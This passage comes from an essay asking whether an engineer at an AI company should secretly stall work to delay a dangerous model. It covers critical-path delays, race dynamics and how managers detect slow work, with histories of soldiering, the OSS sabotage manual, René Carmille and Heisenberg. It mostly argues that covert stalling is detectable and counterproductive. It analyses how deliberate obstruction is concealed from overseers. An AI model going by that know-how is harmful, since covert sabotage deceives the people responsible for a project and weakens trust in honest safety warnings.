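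Spending money may work better on later tasks in the critical path. A late task with no float normally delays a project by the full length of the slip, but GAO makes an exception where later tasks can finish sooner than planned. If the software arrives 3.6 months late and the company rents enough extra chips to cut the training run from three months to two, it recovers one month. Brooks's objections to adding people, who need training and coordination, do not apply to extra chips, provided that the software can use them.

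A company that is worried enough could also start a second team on a different design. The software would then be ready when the faster team finished, however slowly the engineer worked. The Manhattan Project developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time, so a physicist who delayed only one of them could not have kept the United States from having a bomb.

While the forty colleagues who depend on her wait, their managers could assign them to research for the following model. The model planned for next year would still be late, but its successor might then need less time and could be finished on the company's original schedule.

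Some of these remedies could make the technology more dangerous. GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* warns that quality can fall when a project uses less experienced people, does tasks in parallel that should be done in sequence, or relies on prolonged overtime. It also lists reducing the project's scope as a technique. Brooks thought that late projects usually lose some of their scope anyway. If managers do not cut it openly, he wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month*, it disappears through hasty design and incomplete testing. An engineer who stalls because she fears a catastrophe could therefore cause a model to be released on the original date after fewer tests.

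### When somebody else is building it too

Suppose the project does finish late. If a second organisation is building the same technology, the technology arrives on the earlier of two dates. Call the lead L, the number of months by which the first organisation would beat the second. A delay of d months to the leader then postpones the technology by

min(d, L)

which can never be more than the lead.

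If the project leads its rival by six months, quitting postpones the technology by 4.5 months, the full delay to the project. Stalling delays the project by 4.8 months on average but postpones the technology by 4.6, because there is about a 23 per cent chance that the delay exceeds six months and the rival finishes first. If the lead is two months, quitting and stalling both postpone the technology by exactly two months, because the rival finishes first either way.

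If the engineer works for the organisation that is behind, her stalling extends its rival's lead without postponing the technology. She might welcome that if the rival is more careful.

The formula treats the rival's date as fixed, but the rival's progress may depend on the leader's. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who argue that more safety researchers should work on buying time, mention a technique that made Google's language model PaLM about 15 per cent faster to train. Google published the technique, so other developers could use it too. A rival that copies the leader is delayed when the leader is. If the rival slips by s months as a result, the technology arrives min(d, L + s) months later. For example, if the lead is two months, the leader slips by 4.5 months and the rival slips by half as much, the technology arrives 4.25 months later instead of two.

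The rival may equally well speed up. Rumours that the leader is in trouble could attract investors and recruits to the rival, which would make s negative. If the leader was two months ahead and the rival finishes three months sooner than it otherwise would have, the technology arrives a month earlier than if the engineer had worked normally. There is little evidence about which reaction is more likely.

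A delay could also change which company develops the technology first, which could matter more than a few months' difference in timing. Larsen and colleagues think slowing the leading company is worthwhile when it cares about safety and has a sizeable lead. They guessed that a group of the more careful companies was more than six months ahead of less careful ones, but that guess is several years old, and anyone relying on the argument now would need to measure the gaps again. If only a few very large projects are in contention, they expect slowing the most cautious one to do more harm than good.

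A lead also gives a cautious company time to work on safety. A company that is six months ahead can stop for four months to test its finished model and still be first. If the engineer has already used up 4.5 months of that lead without making anything safer, her managers have only six weeks left for testing, and they may decide to skip it.

Her answer might be that no company knows how to make the technology safe, so it hardly matters which one builds it. Larsen and colleagues similarly believe that most of the danger comes from the lack of any solution, and they would accept a somewhat higher risk of a less careful developer winning in return for more time to find a solution. Larsen still considers that risk the strongest argument against buying time. Someone who expects a careful company to succeed where a careless one would fail should worry about it much more.

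Grace describes a case in which a developer does better to slow down even though its rival puts everything into speed. The developer can divide its effort between safety and speed. Complete safety would reduce its chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero, but half of the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. With the other figures she chose, the developer should still put everything into safety, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than the chance of winning. She says that her models are probably not very good and that small changes in the figures can reverse the result. Slowing down helps in this model because the developer puts the effort it saves into safety research that the rival can use. Even if the result holds, a staller could not rely on it, because an engineer who wastes time produces no such research.

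### Restraint that a rival cannot see

Companies or countries that fear a technology may each be willing to hold back if the others do. Grace illustrates this with a simple game in which two sides each decide whether to build it. A side that builds loses one unit. If either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both lose ten. If there is no disaster, a side that built alone takes ten from the other. One side's expected results are as follows.

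| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −6 | −1 |
| This side holds back | −10 | 0 |

This side loses less by building if the rival builds, but does better by holding back if the rival holds back. Both sides would prefer that neither built, and once both have stopped, neither gains by starting again. But each must decide before knowing what the other will do. If p is the probability that the rival builds, this side expects −1 − 5p from building and −10p from holding back, so it should hold back only when p is below 20 per cent.

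A public pause that outsiders could verify might bring a rival's estimate of p below that figure, but secret stalling can't, because the staller tries to make everything look normal. The rival sees the company hiring engineers, buying chips and promising a new model, and reasonably concludes that it is building as fast as it can. If news of the late software leaks, the rival learns only that the company has run into difficulties, which gives the rival no reason to slow down and perhaps a reason to hurry.

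The rival would also be right not to trust what it saw, because the engineer's managers have not decided to hold back and will make up the lost time as soon as they can. She cannot promise anything on their behalf. Even if someone at the rival company were stalling for the same reason, neither of them could tell the other company's management, so both companies would still believe they were in a race.

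Larsen and colleagues describe how a delay could spread. A company tests a model, finds that it behaves dangerously, slows down and warns other companies. Those companies then have a reason to slow down too, and they may be able to run the same test. Larsen and colleagues also think companies have less incentive to race when their leaders trust each other and know that each is taking reasonable precautions. A secret delay creates neither that knowledge nor that trust. Open resistance sometimes can, since people at other companies can at least learn from a petition or a public resignation that somebody inside wants to stop.

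### When small delays add up

A defender of stalling can accept much of this and reply that even a short delay can be worth having. A month's delay gives everybody working on safety an extra month. If there were 1,000 such people, that would be 1,000 person-months of research, more than the engineer could do herself in eighty years. Larsen and colleagues make this multiplication one of their main arguments for buying time. Compared with that gain, a small chance of discovery or a few weeks of float may seem minor.

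The value of the month depends on when it comes. They expect time to be worth most just before someone builds the dangerous system, because by then there should be more safety researchers, who would know what kind of system they were dealing with and could use advanced AI. They consider it plausible that a year of research with such help would be worth five to ten times as much as a year when they wrote. If the engineer delays a model that turns out to be harmless, she gains one of the less valuable months, and her company may have made up the lost time before the more valuable ones arrive.

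Some people can benefit from a delay without knowing about it. A safety researcher who works steadily will have done another month's work by the time the model appears. Legislators cannot plan to use an extra month they don't know about, and they may have set their timetable by the date the company announced. A public delay of the same length could therefore be worth more. In the worked example, the engineer could gain almost as much time by quitting, and she could then spend the year on safety research or on persuading legislators.

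She may also not be the only person stalling. How much several people can delay a project depends on whether their tasks follow one another. If five engineers on the critical path each lose half a month on consecutive tasks, the project finishes two and a half months late. If their tasks run side by side, it finishes only half a month late, because the delays overlap.

Stalling at several companies could also raise the limit set by the lead. If staff at the rival delay it by three months, a two-month lead becomes five months, and the engineer's full delay of about 4.5 months at her own company would delay the technology. But stallers hide what they are doing, so without something like the open pledge proposed for AI researchers, she can only guess whether anyone at the rival is stalling too. Worried employees may also cluster at the companies that take the danger most seriously. Widespread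 stalling would then slow those companies most and help careless ones overtake them.

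## How long deliberate delay can stay hidden

The fourth premise of the case for stalling is that a real delay can stay hidden for long enough to matter. The comparison between quitting and stalling used an invented figure of 5 per cent for the chance each month that the engineer's managers would find her out. But stalling can fail even if they don't realise that she is working slowly on purpose. If they think she is struggling and give the software to someone faster, she loses her key position.

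### What an employer can see

An employer usually sees what a worker produces but not how hard she tried. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, here the employer, relies on an agent, here the worker, who has aims of her own and knows things that the principal does not. In its simplest form,

result = effort + circumstances

and the employer observes only the result. When the engineer's software is late, she may have worked slowly or the problem may have been hard. She knows which, and her manager has to guess.

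Employers can misjudge good work as well as slow work. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) draws on interviews with 50 middle managers whose superiors wanted to see AI succeed. Some pretended that an AI tool had written an error-free draft when it had produced nothing coherent. Their superiors saw a good draft and could not tell where it had come from.

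The textbook way to get workers to try hard is to pay them for results. This would do little to stop a staller, who wants the project to be late and may accept a smaller bonus to delay it. Her employer has to rely on evidence of stalling instead, and there is more of it the longer the delay lasts.

Suppose that honest engineers' finishing times on a task like hers are normally distributed around the planned date with a standard deviation of three months, so that about two in three finish within three months of that date. In the earlier example, working for a year at 70 per cent of normal speed delayed the project by 3.6 months. An honest engineer would be at least that late about 12 per cent of the time. A staller who adds 3.6 months on top of the usual variation would be at least that late half the time, so a delay of at least 3.6 months is about 4.3 times as likely if the engineer is stalling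 as if she is honest. At 90 per cent of normal speed she would lose 1.2 months, and a delay of at least that length is only about 1.5 times as likely if she is stalling.

If one engineer in a hundred is stalling, the odds that a particular engineer is doing so start at 1 to 99. After n similar tasks, each at least 3.6 months late, the odds become

(1/99) × 4.3ⁿ

One late task raises the probability that the engineer is stalling deliberately from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and three raise it to about 45 per cent. In practice, suspicion of deceit would grow more slowly, because a manager would also consider other explanations, such as the engineer being weak at the job. But a company has reason to replace a weak engineer too. A constant 5 per cent risk is therefore unrealistic, because managers become more likely to act with each deadline she misses.

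Her key position makes delay harder to hide, because forty colleagues are waiting for her software and managers watch critical tasks most closely. Her specialised work gives her some protection, since few people can judge how long it should take. But the colleague who understands her software can judge it, and her managers would ask him.

### Groups that slow down together

Most of what we know about hidden slow work comes from groups. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) described it as almost universal in industry, where Americans called it "soldiering". He distinguished natural soldiering, which comes from liking an easy pace, from systematic soldiering, in which workers hold back because they think it serves their interests. He believed that workers did most systematic soldiering to keep employers from learning how fast the work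 could go. They expected an employer who found out to demand the faster pace for little or no extra pay. Older men taught younger ones to hold back and pressured anyone who might set a new record.

Taylor wrote that employers judged a fair day's work from their own fading experience, from casual observation, or at best from records of the quickest time for each job. An employer might feel almost certain that a job could be done faster, but he rarely forced the pace without a record to prove it. Soldiering, or deliberately working slowly, could therefore continue even when employers suspected it. Some workers did it openly. Taylor timed a labourer who walked to and from work at three or four miles an hour but slowed to one mile an hour when returning with an empty wheelbarrow. The foreman said that he could keep such men from sitting down, but that nobody could make them hurry.

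Taylor claimed that many workers did only a third to a half of a proper day's work. This was an assertion rather than a measurement, and he was promoting a management system that looked more valuable the more time workers seemed to waste.

In 1944 the sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a machine operator in a metalworking plant near Chicago, and a month later he began keeping notes on the shop. The operators were paid by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. When the price per piece was generous, they worked until they had earned about $1.25 an hour and then idled, because they feared that the company would cut the price if anybody handed in more. When the price was too low for them to hope to beat 85 cents, they also slowed down, because they would get the 85 cents anyway. Roy's article, which appeared in French as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*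 (2000), reports that the group was holding back output "day in and day out".

Roy's shop was an unusually easy place to work slowly. In his introduction to *Un sociologue à l'usine*, a collection of Roy's articles, Jean-Michel Chapoulie writes that the plant hardly ever dismissed anyone because wartime labour was so scarce. One man who wanted to lose his job got a transfer to another department instead. Roy also worked from three in the afternoon until eleven at night, when there were fewer supervisors. Chapoulie warns against applying the detailed findings to other workers in other periods. The same operators sometimes cooperated with other groups to break management's rules in ways that raised output. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in the plant about thirty years later, recalls in Social Science Space's *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* that he wondered why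 everyone was working so hard.

Some groups limited output openly. *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (Joiner and Kennedy, 1942) lists limits on production among American workers' responses to incentive pay, along with refusing to work beside "pace-setters". In 1938, union members at the Wisconsin Motor Corporation agreed on a daily ceiling on the piecework pay they would draw, and from 1944 the union could fine or expel anyone who broke the rule. The employer knew about the limit and kept the accounts for it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scofield v. NLRB*, members could produce more than the ceiling, but the company held back the extra wages and paid them out on days when, for instance, a machine broke down.

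The political scientist James C. Scott studied people with much less power in a Malaysian rice-growing village, where he lived in the late 1970s. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes how poor villagers used foot-dragging, feigned ignorance and false compliance against landowners they could not safely defy. When combine harvesters took away their harvest wages, groups of women tried to avoid planting rice for the farmers who had hired the machines. They said they had other work and never announced a boycott. The women gave up even this hidden resistance when it became clear that the farmers could replace them with labour from outside.

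Scott thought such resistance needed little organisation because neighbours understood what was going on and kept quiet. Landowners and officials often kept quiet too, since complaining publicly would have shown how little control they had.

A lone staller has almost none of this cover. Employers judge workers partly by comparing them with one another. If every operator stops at $1.25 an hour, that looks like the most the job allows, but the engineer's colleagues are working at full speed. They also want her software, whereas Roy's fellow operators benefited from one another's restraint. The machine shop's operators and the Malaysian villagers mainly wanted better terms, and didn't need to stop the factory from shipping engines or the village from growing rice.

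Nobody knows how often people who stall alone succeed. Researchers discover hidden slow work when they join the group, as Roy did, or when somebody is caught or confesses, so they miss anyone who succeeds alone and never mentions it. Someone who claims credit years later may be making excuses for ordinary failure, a possibility that also complicates the dispute over Werner Heisenberg and the German atomic bomb.

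### The wartime sabotage manual

In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American intelligence agency that preceded the CIA, produced a *Simple Sabotage Field Manual*. It was meant to help people in German-occupied Europe hinder the German war effort without weapons or training. It covered both minor physical damage and deliberate inefficiency by people doing their normal jobs. Its immediate readers were OSS officers, who were to pass suitable material on to sympathetic civilians through agents, leaflets and radio broadcasts.

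The manual is now better known as a joke about office life. *How World War II Bureaucratic Sabotage Endures in the Defense Department*, an essay in favour of reforming the American military bureaucracy, argues that modern workplaces have adopted many of its methods as normal procedure. If so, an outsider would struggle to tell a saboteur from a conscientious official with too many rules to follow. Such sabotage would be easy to hide, but it might make little difference in an organisation that is already slow.

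There is no good evidence of how much the manual achieved. Occupied factories also suffered from bombing, shortages and workers who were already slow without American encouragement, and there were no comparable factories where nobody had received the advice. The manual itself says that one person's acts would have a limited effect, and that saboteurs might lose heart unless they felt part of a large, unseen group. The manual is therefore weak evidence that a single insider can hold up a project.

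The essay also suggests that people put up with slow procedures in quiet times and abandon them in an emergency. That is an opinion based on the writer's experience of government, but if it is right, an AI company that believes it is in a race would tolerate unexplained slowness less than a government office would.

### René Carmille's punched cards

René Carmille, a French army officer and expert on punched-card machines, is probably the best-known official whom admirers credit with a long covert delay. He ran the statistical service of the Vichy regime, which governed France after its defeat by Germany in 1940. Lévy (2020) openly sets out to defend him in *Justice pour René Carmille*.

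Carmille's service used population statistics as cover for building a card file of 2.5 million demobilised soldiers, and by the summer of 1942 it had prepared the secret mobilisation of 250,000 men. A collaborationist newspaper had exposed this purpose in December 1940, but the service carried on.

In June 1941 Vichy ordered Jews to register with the local authorities. Carmille promised Xavier Vallat, the commissioner for Jewish affairs, that his machines would process the results. About 110,000 forms went to the service's offices in Clermont-Ferrand and Limoges. According to Lévy, Carmille gave spoken instructions to delay the work for as long as possible. Three years later the work had produced only a table counting Jews by sex, district, nationality and occupation, without names. The table was still unfinished when the Germans arrested Carmille.

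Carmille had also agreed to include a question about "Jewish race" in a census of occupations in July 1941. Lévy knows of only one use of the answers, which was to excuse a few young men from Vichy's compulsory youth camps.

If Lévy is right, Carmille hid a deliberate delay for nearly three years. But he ran the service, and Vallat depended on him to explain what the machines could do. He also had help from the staff of two regional offices, who carried out his instructions whether or not they knew the reason. The work faced genuine obstacles too, because many of the people on the forms had been born abroad or in Alsace, which Germany had annexed, and so had no identity number for the machines to use.

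Carmille's slow processing does not seem to have given him away. He belonged to Marco Polo, a Resistance intelligence network. In November 1943 a truck that the German staff in Lyon used as a communications centre exploded, and the Gestapo began tracing the network's members. Somebody warned Carmille, but he stayed at his post. The Gestapo arrested him and his chief of staff, Raymond Jaouen, on 3 February 1944. Jaouen suffocated on the train to Dachau, and Carmille died of typhus in the camp on 25 January 1945.

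People still dispute what Carmille intended. Lévy treats the promise to Vallat as a decoy, but a sincere offer from an official who wanted more work for his machines would have looked the same on paper. Because Carmille gave his instructions orally, the archives may never show whether the offer was sincere. Two official French reports examined the wartime files in the 1990s, and Carmille's son contested their account.

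His record in Algeria is harder to defend. The service's office in Algiers tested codes that separated Jews and Muslims from other residents. After the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, French commanders used Carmille's cards to raise an army quickly, and they put Algerian Jews in separate labour units under harsh discipline. Lévy acknowledges that this mobilisation was discriminatory. Carmille could slow the processing in Lyon's regional offices, but he could not control how others used the tools he had already built.

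It is also unclear how many people the delay saved. Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) made Carmille famous in the United States, and some popular accounts credit him with saving tens of thousands of Jews. But when French police arrested 13,152 Jews in and around Paris in July 1942, they relied mainly on the Paris police's own card index. Carmille may well have prevented officials from getting a more dangerous list, one that machines could search. To estimate how many people this saved, a historian would need to know whom the police could have found only with such a list, and nobody has established that.

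### What concealment costs other people

When a company discovers that one engineer has been stalling, it has reason to re-examine everyone else whose work was late. On the invented figures above, about 23 in every 24 engineers who miss a date by 3.6 months or more are honest. Some of these honest engineers could lose responsibility or their jobs if managers began to treat lateness as disloyalty. Colleagues who had signed a petition or asked for more safety tests would be obvious suspects, even though they had raised their concerns openly.

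The company would probably also watch its staff more closely. Taylor responded to soldiering by keeping accurate records of each man's output, raising the pay of those who improved and dismissing those who stayed below the standard. When the French authorities set up a national identity card system, the interior ministry imposed strict filing rules to protect the applications from sabotage. Measures like these affect everybody. An AI company might restrict who can see its plans or change its software, which would leave fewer employees able to notice a danger and report it.

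Taylor thought the deception itself did harm. He wrote that straightforward workers became "more or less hypocritical" and came to see their employer as an antagonist, until they suspected even his reasonable proposals. He blamed this partly on employers who had cut piece rates when men worked harder. At an AI company, managers might become just as suspicious of reasonable requests from staff, such as one for three more weeks of testing.

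The essay on the OSS manual shows how a campaign against obstruction could weaken safety checks. Its remedies include fewer approvals and an "Assume Go" memo, under which a change goes ahead unless its opponents write the case against it. This may be sensible for office software, but if a company applied the same rule to training runs, a cautious employee would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas before, its developers might have had to show that it was safe. If a company adopted such a rule after catching a staller, it could end up less careful than it was before she started.

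She would also make her warnings less credible. If her managers found her out, and a year later she told a regulator that the company was hiding dangerous test results, the company could reply that she had misled it about her work for months. The regulator might then doubt her other technical claims, including any honest ones about faults in the software.

Even if nobody discovers the staller, concealment limits what she can say. She cannot easily argue in a meeting that the project should stop while trying to look as if she wants it to succeed. If she reports a real fault, she may exaggerate it to gain time, and her colleagues will plan around the exaggeration. Bob Peurifoy held up weapon designs openly, and a senator still listened to him. A discovered staller could still produce test results that other people can repeat, but they would have little reason to rely on her judgement where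 the results were unclear.

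## Whether German physicists stalled the atomic bomb

Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, was the most influential scientist in Germany's wartime research on uranium. Germany never built an atomic bomb, and some writers credit him with preventing one by stalling. His case has far better sources than Carmille's. Eavesdroppers recorded Heisenberg and nine other German scientists on the evening they learned of the bombing of Hiroshima, before they had time to agree on a story. Historians have had the transcripts since 1992 and still disagree about what he did.

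### The uranium project, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. Each split, or fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Germany began a secret uranium project in April 1939. After the war started that September, the army drafted Heisenberg and other physicists to find out whether fission had a military use.

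Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily. A reactor, which the Germans called an "engine" or a "machine", can run on natural uranium if another material slows the neutrons down. A uranium bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235, which is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Heisenberg explained this to the army in a two-part report of 1939 and 1940, mostly about reactors. In 1940 his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the army that a reactor could produce material for a bomb. The element he had in mind proved unstable, but in August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist outside Heisenberg's group, suggested using the longer-lived element it decays into, now called plutonium.

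In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, given on 26 February 1942, Heisenberg told senior research officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable force". He added that a working reactor would produce a second explosive, element 94 (plutonium), which chemists could extract much more easily. He did not yet have a working reactor, but he said experiments in Leipzig showed that one was possible.

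On 4 June Heisenberg briefed a meeting that included Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Attendees later recalled that Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, and that Heisenberg answered "about the size of a pineapple". The researchers told Speer that building a bomb with the resources they had would take at least three to five years, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Speer remembered a figure of at least two years, even with full support. He also wrote in his memoirs that the physicists asked for so little money that he offered them more, which they said they could not use yet.

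The government decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb and let the reactor research continue on a modest scale. Heisenberg led one group in Berlin, and the army physicist Kurt Diebner led another. Both groups depended on heavy water from occupied Norway to slow the neutrons in their reactors, and in February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed about 500 kilograms of it. In the last weeks of the war, Heisenberg's team assembled a final reactor at Haigerloch in southern Germany. It failed to sustain a chain reaction, which the Allies had achieved nearly two and a half years earlier.

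### The visit to Copenhagen

In September 1941 Heisenberg lectured at a German propaganda institute in occupied Copenhagen and visited his old mentor, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. On a walk, where the secret police could not overhear them, Heisenberg hinted that nuclear weapons were possible. Bohr was appalled and broke off the conversation.

Heisenberg later told Klaus Gottstein, who has written a sympathetic account of him, that he had wanted Bohr's opinion on whether physicists everywhere might agree not to build atomic weapons. He said he had feared a treason charge and spoken so indirectly that Bohr misunderstood him. Weizsäcker, who was also in Copenhagen, told the American broadcaster WGBH that Heisenberg came back within half an hour and called the talk "a complete failure".

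Bohr remembered a different conversation. In the late 1950s he read Heisenberg's version in a book and drafted several letters disputing it, but he never sent them. According to a second-hand account in Physics Today's *Heisenberg's message to Bohr*, Bohr said that Heisenberg had predicted a German victory and invited him to help build a new Europe based on nuclear energy. Gottstein accepts that Heisenberg then expected Germany to win and that he urged Bohr to get on better with the German diplomats in Copenhagen.

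Even by Heisenberg's own account, he went to Copenhagen to propose that scientists on both sides hold back together, not to stall. His proposal could work only if the other side knew about it. He also had a patriotic reason for making it. His wife wrote that the idea of the United States building atomic bombs and using them on Germany tormented him. If both sides had stopped, Germany would have lost a project he already thought it could not finish during the war, while the Americans would have given up a weapon they had the industry to build.

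### A warning from Berlin

One wartime report describes Heisenberg as stalling. Early in 1941 Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist, escaped from Berlin to the United States with a message from Houtermans. Reiche passed it to Rudolf Ladenburg, a Princeton physicist, who wrote in April to Lyman Briggs, head of the American government's uranium committee. Ladenburg reported that many German physicists were working on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, who was trying to delay the work as much as he could because he feared what would happen if it succeeded. Ladenburg added that Heisenberg could not avoid carrying out his orders, so the Americans should hurry.

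The message is valuable evidence because in 1941 nobody was trying to protect a post-war reputation, and Houtermans took a serious risk by sending it. But Briggs received it at third hand, and Houtermans did not work in Heisenberg's group. Heisenberg may have told Houtermans that he was holding back, or Houtermans may have inferred it from a general lack of enthusiasm. The message also didn't describe anything Heisenberg had done to slow the work. A few months later Houtermans wrote the report recommending plutonium, so someone who feared a German bomb could still contribute to the research.

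### Powers, Rose and Walker

The journalist Thomas Powers made the fullest case that German physicists stalled the bomb in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). He argued that Heisenberg "killed" the project rather than just standing aside and letting it die. Powers drew on Reiche's warning, the visit to Copenhagen and Speer's recollection that the physicists "didn't want to put much into it".

Heisenberg's lecture of February 1942 is hard to reconcile with this. If he was trying to kill the bomb project, he had little reason to tell ministers that a reactor would give them an explosive that could be extracted chemically. Powers's defenders can reply that Weizsäcker and Houtermans had already reported the idea, so omitting it might have looked suspicious. But the estimate the physicists gave Speer was not inflated either. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, just over three years after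 their meeting with Speer, with far more money and no enemy bombing its factories. An honest adviser could easily have told Speer that Germany would need three to five years.

The historian Paul Lawrence Rose reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998). He thought Heisenberg would certainly have built a bomb if he could have, but failed because he misunderstood the physics and greatly overestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. In Rose's view, the physicists' claim that conscience held them back was an excuse they invented after Germany lost the war.

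Heisenberg did make errors, but they are weak evidence of what he would have done without them. Nobody both ordered him to build a bomb and gave him the means. Gottstein writes that Heisenberg was relieved to be spared the choice between obeying such an order and risking his life by refusing or sabotaging it. If that is true, Heisenberg himself may not have known what he would have chosen.

The historian Mark Walker argued in 1989 that German scientists did not conspire to withhold a bomb from Hitler, and that nobody needed to stall. German officials and scientists believed that nuclear weapons could not be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly, so the government put its resources elsewhere. When the Farm Hall transcripts became public, historians generally thought they confirmed Walker's analysis, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022).

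In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Walker separates questions that people often conflate when they argue about Heisenberg's character, including whether the Germans knew how to build a bomb, whether they could have built one and whether they tried. Someone can know roughly how a bomb works without having the factories to make one, or want a bomb without trying to build it. Walker also examines how the physicists had to justify their war work to foreign colleagues, some of whom had fled Germany and suffered terrible losses. He treats the legend about the Copenhagen visit as part of that history.

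### The recordings at Farm Hall

In July 1945 the British moved ten German scientists to Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and held them there for six months. They included Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Hahn and Diebner, as well as Max von Laue, who had not worked on uranium. British intelligence had hidden microphones in the walls. Staff recorded the conversations on shellac discs, transcribed the parts they considered useful and translated them into English. They then resurfaced and reused the discs. Historians therefore have only a selection of what the men said, mostly in translation and without their tone of voice.

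On 6 August the officer in charge told Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at dinner. Heisenberg suggested that some "dilettante" had fooled the American authorities. After a radio announcement at nine o'clock removed all doubt, the men began to argue about why Germany had not built one first.

Weizsäcker said the physicists had not wanted to build a bomb "on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war. "I don't believe that," Hahn answered, "but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium, later told Diebner that Weizsäcker might be speaking for himself but not for all of them. Weizsäcker also contradicted himself that evening, saying that with an earlier start they might have had a bomb by the winter of 1944–45.

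Heisenberg's remarks were less clear. He said he had never thought they would make a bomb, and that "at the bottom of my heart" he had been glad to be working on an engine. He also said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men on the project. By "moral courage" he probably meant nerve rather than conscience. Bagge remarked the same night that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, the physicists would have lost their heads.

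Powers and Rose can both quote these conversations accurately. Readers who believe the physicists stalled can cite Heisenberg's gladness and Weizsäcker's principle, while those who doubt it can cite Hahn's disbelief, Bagge's irritation, or the physicist Karl Wirtz, who said that everything would have been all right if they had gone "all out" from 1939. Interviewed in 1993, Weizsäcker thought the transcripts confirmed everything he and his colleagues had said in public.

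### Fifty kilograms or thirteen tons

Much of the dispute concerns the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. A country at war might hope to separate tens of kilograms of uranium-235, but not several tons. An adviser's overestimate could therefore help stop a bomb project, whether it was deliberate or a mistake.

At dinner on 6 August, Heisenberg doubted that the Americans could have ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked why he used to say that a bomb needed 50 kilograms and was now talking about two tons. Heisenberg would not commit himself. Later, alone with Hahn, he explained his reasoning. If each fission releases two neutrons that cause further fissions, the number doubles at every step, and after 80 steps it reaches 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. That is roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. He assumed that a neutron travels about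 6 centimetres between collisions and goes off in a random direction each time, so that after 80 collisions it has typically moved

6 × √80 ≈ 54 cm

from where it started. He took this distance as the radius of the bomb and said that it would weigh about a ton.

Bernstein and Cassidy point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that a ball of uranium that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry. Heisenberg's method was also wrong, because he had worked out how large a lump would have to be to contain a whole chain of 80 collisions. A chain reaction will grow in a much smaller lump if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission before its neutrons escape. On 14 August he gave his colleagues a better calculation, with a radius of 6.2 centimetres, or about 19 kilograms. The actual figure is about 50 kilograms for a bare ball of pure uranium-235, and less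 if a surrounding layer reflects neutrons back into it.

Rose believed that Heisenberg had thought in tons throughout the war. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, argue that Rose misread the report of 1939. In it Heisenberg imagined putting a source of neutrons inside a uranium ball that was part of a reactor, and compared the number escaping each second, n′, with the number the source supplied, n. If R is the ball's radius and R_c is the critical radius, his formula amounts to

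n′/n = 1 / cos(πR / 2R_c)

At half the critical radius, about 1.4 neutrons escape for each one supplied, and at nine tenths of it, about 6.4. At the critical radius the ratio becomes infinite, because the reaction no longer needs the source. Heisenberg therefore had a sound idea of critical size in 1939, at least for a reactor. Rose took n to be the neutrons that the uranium itself produced, which made the idea look confused.

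Meyer and Schwarz also cite an unsigned report to the army from early 1942, which estimated the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms. They agree with Walker that the estimate must have come from Heisenberg. It also fits Hahn's memory of 50 kilograms. But Heisenberg told Hahn at Farm Hall that he had never worked out the figure, because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235.

Meyer and Schwarz suspect that Heisenberg knew better and was hiding his knowledge from possible eavesdroppers so that he could bargain with it later. This is hard to believe, because when Diebner wondered about hidden microphones a month earlier, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to think that he was concealing a deeper understanding from Hahn.

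Whichever account is right, the 1942 report weakens the claim that a false figure stopped the German bomb. The army had an estimate in kilograms before the government made its decision. But Germany had no way to separate even that much uranium-235, a difficulty Heisenberg did not have to invent.

### What could prove that he stalled

To show that Heisenberg stalled, a historian would need evidence that he deliberately did something to delay the project. His relief at working on a reactor shows at most that he did not want a bomb. The choices that might have delayed the project all have other explanations.

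| What happened | If someone was stalling | If it was an honest mistake | If a bomb was a low priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg made no full calculation of the critical mass | He avoided learning that a bomb might be practical | He trusted a rough estimate | He did not need an exact figure for a weapon nobody had ordered |
| The project treated separating uranium-235 as secondary | He neglected the most direct route to a bomb | He underestimated what large factories could do | A reactor seemed achievable and more interesting |
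| The physicists asked Speer for little money | They kept the project small on purpose | They did not see how much a large effort could achieve | A small research programme could not spend more |
| The reactor groups used heavy water instead of graphite | Somebody falsified the graphite measurements | Impurities in the graphite misled them | Purer graphite seemed too expensive |

The historian Richard Rhodes has mentioned speculation that the graphite measurements were falsified, but he thinks there is no real evidence for it and that somebody made a mistake. Bagge complained at Farm Hall that he had built his separation apparatus against Heisenberg's wishes. His complaint is consistent with Heisenberg stalling, but also with Heisenberg preferring another project.

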